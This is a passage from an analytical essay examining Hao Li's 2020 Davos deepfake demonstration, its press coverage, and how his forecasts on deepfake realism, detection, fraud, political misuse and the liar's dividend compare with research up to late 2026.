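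All these warnings are about public life. The BBC noted that in the vast majority of early cases, people had put celebrities' faces onto porn performers. The "vulnerable groups" in the Forum's summary may refer to the targets of such videos, but Li didn't mention them in his remarks to the BBC.

### Patrini's objections

Giorgio Patrini, director of the Dutch company Deeptrace, told BBC News that it was fairly easy to make a convincing deepfake of someone the viewer doesn't know. Politicians and celebrities were much harder to fake, because millions of people know their voices and expressions. The forger would also have to imitate the person's voice and write something they might credibly say. The best tools were free online but took expertise to use, and Patrini thought it would be years before they became widely accessible. Deeptrace tracked deepfakes and had built a tool to detect them,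 so it had little commercial reason to play down the threat.

The installation supports some of this. Its faces were among the best known in the world, and the result was comical. It didn't change visitors' voices, so a visitor who looked like Theresa May still sounded like themselves. Li's clip of the world leader is a counterexample, since it convinced Thomas, who presumably knew the face. But a team of specialists made that clip, so it doesn't contradict Patrini's point about skill.

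At EmTech Li had cited Zao as evidence that face swaps no longer took much skill, but Zao offered only a fixed menu of clips, so nobody could use it to fake a statement by a president. Patrini had the stronger argument about elections in January 2020, but his point about familiar faces hardly applies to private individuals, because most people who see a fake of a schoolteacher or a company accountant have never met them.

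Li and Patrini disagreed mainly about timing. Patrini also expected indistinguishable deepfakes to become commonplace eventually, and thought they could be a serious political weapon. He was more hopeful than Li about detection, which he compared to regularly updated antivirus software. Li had told WBUR that even the best possible algorithm would fail.

### Seller and critic

The installation's official purpose was to warn people, and Li told fxguide that the best way to show the technology's dangers was to let world leaders try it themselves. According to the same article, Pinscreen developed the technology mainly to build virtual assistants and fashion avatars, and Li acknowledged that some visitors were interested in commercial uses. He told the BBC that Pinscreen would sell its software only to businesses, so the executives at the installation were also potential customers.

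By August the emphasis had changed. In its abstract for ACM SIGGRAPH (2020), Pinscreen called the swap "the first zero-shot real-time deepfake system", presented it alongside a photorealistic virtual assistant, and did not mention danger. During the show, Li chatted with a virtual version of his wife.

Li saw no contradiction between his two roles. In March 2021 he said of these technologies, "We can't just stopping using them, because someone else will use them ..." (Vitagliano, 2021, *An interview with Hao Li*). He thought the right course was to keep them from getting out of control, starting by educating the public to "inoculate" it. He compared deepfakes to spam, which nobody has managed to stop, but filters mostly catch it and people have learned to recognize it. He accepted that awareness wasn't enough and wanted platforms to flag suspicious material automatically before it spread.

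Li's first argument is strong for face swaps in general, since free tools were already online and Pinscreen could not have recalled them. It is weaker for Pinscreen's live system. If the company really was first to build one that worked on anyone, it made the technology arrive sooner, even if others might soon have caught up. Li also told Vitagliano that the goal should be to make deceptive content as difficult to create as possible, while his company's research was making convincing faces quicker to produce. Selling only to businesses helps, as long as the customers are careful and nobody copies the method.

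Inoculation also increases the liar's dividend, because people who learn that any video might be fake become harder to fool with a forgery but easier to persuade that real footage is fake. Which effect is larger depends on whether people learn to tell fakes from real footage or just learn to distrust both. A comical swap may even teach them that fakes are easy to spot. Li said that the prepared clips shocked visitors, who then asked how lawmakers could help prevent misuse. That suggests the demonstration got their attention, but not that it made them better at judging videos.

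### How the press covered Davos

The BBC's Thomas was the most useful reporter on the harms. He tried the swap, said plainly that it was comical, described the clip separately and included Patrini's disagreement. The article is weakest in its opening, which pairs Li's boldest claim with an installation that doesn't support it.

fxguide asked the questions an engineer would ask, and without it little would be known about the webcam, the training frames or the glasses. It didn't press Li on misuse or on his count of the visitors. It was also close to its subject. Seymour, who lent his face to the Sean Bean demonstration, was due to co-chair a conference session at which Li would speak.

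On 29 January, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung ran an article by Judith Kormann under a headline about a deepfake professional who had wanted everyone to be able to fake videos and was now warning that the technology was getting out of control. Li was still working to make faking videos easier when he began giving these warnings, although the headline reads as a story of conversion.

Some of the trade coverage was close to publicity. 80 Level called the demo "both amazing and terrifying" and invited readers to imagine "the potential power of the app". The same sentences, including the typo "help shoe", appear in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Pinscreen's Real-Time Deepfake Demo* (2020). Inside Telecom's *Deepfake installation inspires curiosity and concern* retold the BBC article and changed its meaning in places. For example, the BBC had reported that Deeptrace thought the panic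 over deepfakes was overblown, but Inside Telecom wrote that Deeptrace felt the panic had "subsided".

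## How the forecasts and warnings have held up

Of the two forecasts Li made in September 2019, "six to 12 months" ran out in September 2020 and "two to three years" in September 2022. Whether he was right depends on what "perfect" means. He was closest to right if it means fooling human viewers, and furthest off if it means fooling software.

| Claim | By Li's dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers can't tell | True of some short clips | True of the best short, silent clips, but not of deepfakes in general |
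| Software can't tell | False | False, though many detectors fail on new generators |
| Anyone can make one | Only from a fixed menu of clips | Mostly true |
| Live swaps convince | Li gave no date; comical in January 2020 | Good enough for fraud, by police and expert accounts |

### Viewers

Some deepfakes could fool people by the earlier of Li's dates. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from the spring and autumn of 2020. For one, the researchers hired an actor to play a politician and made a deepfake version of his speech. Viewers who got no warning about deepfakes couldn't tell it from the real recording. But the researchers had trained the software on other footage of the same actor, so the face matched his hair and build, and no viewer knew how the invented politician normally looked.

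A more recent test included face swaps of the same age. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities. Some clips came from Celeb-DF v2, a face-swap collection published in 2020. Participants got 40 of their 84 answers about these clips right, or 48 percent.

Viewers could still see something wrong in the swaps from 2020, although they missed half of them. They wrongly called about 24 percent of the genuine clips fake, so if the swaps had been flawless, viewers should have called about 24 percent of them fake too, rather than half.

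The subtitle of Shykula and colleagues' study, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the main result. The researchers used seven recent video models to generate clips of people speaking in public. Participants identified 52.6 percent of the generated clips as fake and 76.0 percent of the genuine clips as real. Their overall accuracy was about 64 percent, which is poor but better than chance.

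One model, LTX 2.3, did reach the detection rate expected for a flawless fake. When this open-source generator, released in March 2026, started from the first frame of a real video, participants caught only 25.2 percent of its clips, though with 107 answers that figure could be off by about eight points. This is the clearest case of Li's "no way to tell" coming true for viewers, but it came three and a half years after his later deadline and applies only to five-second clips without sound.

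Viewers did better in other recent studies. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 72 percent of deepfake videos and 79 percent of real ones, and were equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants judged whether a speaker really was the named person and were right about 73 percent of the fakes. Much of the difference between studies probably comes from which fakes the researchers chose. In the DF26 study, detection rates ranged from 25 percent for LTX 2.3 to 97 percent for an older tool that animates faces.

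### Software

Li told WBUR that even the best possible algorithm would fail. Any detector that works disproves this for the fakes it catches. Shykula and colleagues tried nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 set of manipulated faces. On Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces, the best had an AUC of 0.94 and the worst 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. Li was therefore wrong about face swaps, the kind of deepfake he demonstrated. The detectors date from 2025 and 2026, so the results show that face swaps leave detectable traces, but not that a newsroom in 2022 could have found them. In 2019, a motion-signature detector that Li worked on had already caught most face swaps of politicians.

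The same nine detectors did far worse on the fully generated clips, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70. The one that had scored 0.94 fell to 0.50. Another scored 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, meaning it nearly always rated the fake as more genuine than the real video.

Much of this failure came from old training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single open-source generator, and its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on. On the fourth it stayed at 0.70. Training on a different generator's clips barely helped, and training on a third's made the detector worse overall. Fakes therefore do contain detectable traces, but finding them takes recent training clips and a lucky choice of generator. The LTX clips that people couldn't distinguish from real footage were among the easier ones for software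 to detect, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 for three of the detectors.

Li has changed his mind. "It's becoming more and more difficult to create an undetectable deepfake," he said in *Why the deepfake video detection race is heating up* (Combs, 2024). By then his university had applied for a patent on a detector, and he was describing the university's research to a newspaper, so some optimism was to be expected. The DF26 results justify that optimism only for people who keep retraining their detectors. An editor who relies on a detector trained on old fakes could do no better than chance, which is roughly what Li's 2019 forecast implied.

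### Ease of use

Making a deepfake in September 2020 still took skill, except with Zao, which offered only a fixed set of clips. Ternovski and colleagues ran 65,000 rounds of training to produce their single clip. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) wrote that convincing manipulation used to be slow, expensive work for professionals, and that models that became popular in 2022 made it possible for everyone else. If they are right, Li's forecast of "six to 12 months" was too short by two years or more.

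The forecast is now almost accurate. In March 2026, Shykula and colleagues got their commercial clips by typing descriptions into a paid website, and the providers refused six requests in total. The team didn't request clips of official statements because of the platform's restrictions. But a description alone produces a stranger, so a forger who wants to fake a particular person needs at least a picture. The LTX clips, which did start from a picture, took about three minutes each on a data-centre graphics card that few people own.

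### Live swaps and fraud

Nobody seems to doubt that live swaps have improved since the BBC's reporter laughed at his own. According to the University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Featured on Scripps News Discussing Real-Time Deepfakes*, Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, told Scripps News that AI tools can now create highly convincing impersonations during live video calls, though some simple tricks still expose them. His university's *Deepfakes Are Getting Harder To Detect—and More Dangerous* describes the realism of deepfakes in low-resolution calls as "high enough to reliably fool nonexperts". These are expert opinions, and the detection rates given earlier all come from recorded clips. In a live call, the worse picture hides flaws, but the viewer can ask the other person to do something.

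Police cases are better evidence that live deception works. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Its victims first got a text from a stranger and later saw her on video calls, where her face was AI-generated. Police said the ring took more than $46 million. The victims had never met the woman, so they had no real face to compare with the one on screen, a weakness Patrini had pointed out in 2020.

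The more famous Hong Kong case is weaker evidence because the deepfakes may not have been generated live. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Police accounts suggest that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage and that the fakes hardly interacted with the employee.

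Fraudsters often don't need a live swap. CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026) describes a North Korean campaign that stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. Its targets joined a call and saw either old webcam footage of someone they knew or a deepfake of a prominent person in the industry. Within seconds a fake audio fault appeared, along with a "repair" that was really malware, so the face didn't have to be very good.

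The total damage is hard to measure. The FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Stone. That count includes scams using cloned voices and fake celebrity endorsements, and it leaves out victims who never realized AI was involved. Li said little about this kind of theft at Davos.

### Fakes in politics

Swissinfo's *Deep fake videos haunt World Economic Forum* (2024) reported that in January 2024, four years after Li's talk, realistic deepfake videos circulated of speeches on the Davos podium that had never taken place. Li's favourite example of a good use of the technology came from the same meeting. An AI tool dubbed Argentine president Javier Milei's speech there into English and matched his lips to the words, and millions of people watched it.

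Li most feared sophisticated fake videos timed to swing an election. A campaign that researchers uncovered in Canada in November 2026 was cruder and much larger. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) traced 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that had posted 3,201 videos since 7 August, mostly about Canada and its trade war with the United States, and drawn 22.1 million plays. The videos combined real influencers' footage with an AI voice and redrawn lips, which makes them facial reenactment, not face swaps. One account took 21 seconds of footage of an American woman talking about dating and looped it forward and backward under a 200-second script about tariffs and Alberta's referendum.

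The network grew from two videos a day to 108, and TikTok applied its AI label to only 4 percent of the videos built on real creators' footage. The network's most-played story, about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump, was made up and drew 5.1 million views. The operators were almost certainly outside North America and had no visible way of making money. They also had no consistent message, using the same clip of one influencer to announce Canada's collapse in one video and its bright independent future in another.

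A video's play count doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind, and experiments on this disagree. In autumn 2020, Christopher Lucas and colleagues tested 5,724 Americans and found little evidence that deepfakes have "a unique ability to fool voters". The deepfakes made people think worse of the target, but so did other fake news and ordinary attack ads, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. This fits Li's calmer comments of 2019. But newer experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, covered by PsyPost, found that deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers suspected a fake.

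Labels are the main legal remedy for deepfakes in the United States, but they may not work well. More than two dozen states have laws on political deepfakes around elections, most of which only require disclosure (The American Prospect, 2026). In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), people watched a deepfake and then answered questions about the guilt of the person in it. Most relied on what the video showed, even after an explicit warning that it was fake, and so did people who said they believed the warning. The researchers couldn't rule out that the way they framed the task had encouraged this. Li was also pessimistic about the law, telling Combs that "even if you punish the person, the harm has already been done."

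### The liar's dividend

Li's first warning at Davos was that people would dismiss genuine video as fake. Schiff and colleagues tested whether such claims help politicians, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation, and others read no response.

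In the two experiments that compared text with video, the lie raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when the scandal was presented as text. In the first experiment, the share of participants opposed to the politician fell with text from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. The lie mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video. A statement that played on general uncertainty about what is real had no effect in either experiment. One that blamed political opponents had no effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

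The change might mean that the liar's dividend grows as people learn about deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two experiments. But the second experiment also took place just after an election and recruited its participants elsewhere, and Schiff and colleagues couldn't say which difference mattered.

A small German experiment from early 2024 found that politicians were rated much higher when they falsely called a real video a deepfake than when they apologized. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Half then read that the politician called it a deepfake, and the others read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4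 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologized.

Comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look better, because an apology confirms the drunkenness. Some of the gap must come from the damage done by confessing, and nobody in the experiment saw the politician stay silent. People who read the deepfake claim rated the video as more likely to be manipulated, but this explains only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores (0.20 of 1.22 points). Together with the American results, the experiment suggests that lying about a video works better than admitting it is real, but has little or no advantage over saying nothing.

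Doubt about video can also cause harm when nobody is lying. Ternovski and colleagues describe how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". Li had told MEL Magazine that people would learn to doubt video, and in this case the police doubted one that was apparently real.

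### What a warning does to an audience

Li wanted to "inoculate" the public by telling people what the technology could do. Experiments by Ternovski and colleagues come close to testing that message. In the first, 1,396 people watched the invented politician call for a law requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw the deepfake. Within each group, half also saw a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

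The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the warning didn't clearly make people doubt the real video more than the fake, but it didn't help them identify the fake either.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched only genuine footage, a 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 percent. It also reduced the share who later agreed, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

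Both samples were volunteers from an online panel, and the warning appeared directly above the clip. Someone who hears a talk at Davos and sees a political video a month later may have forgotten the talk, or may have read more alarming articles since. Ternovski and colleagues also cautioned that they had tested alarming warnings, not training in how to spot fakes.

Training seems to work better. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none. The lessons were written tips on common flaws, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes images. Participants then judged 15 pictures. The lessons improved detection of fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious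 of real images. Another study, described by one of its researchers in The Conway Daily Sun, also found that written information and games helped people spot political deepfakes in video and audio.

But Geissler and colleagues used still images, and tips about flaws go out of date as generators improve. Teaching people what to look for would help little with the LTX clips, which apparently had no flaws that people could see. Advice that doesn't depend on the picture should last longer. Stone tells readers who are asked for money on a call to check the request through a channel the caller doesn't control. This works however realistic the face is, but it is less useful to a voter watching a politician.

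None of these experiments used Li's demonstrations or put anyone in front of a live face swap.
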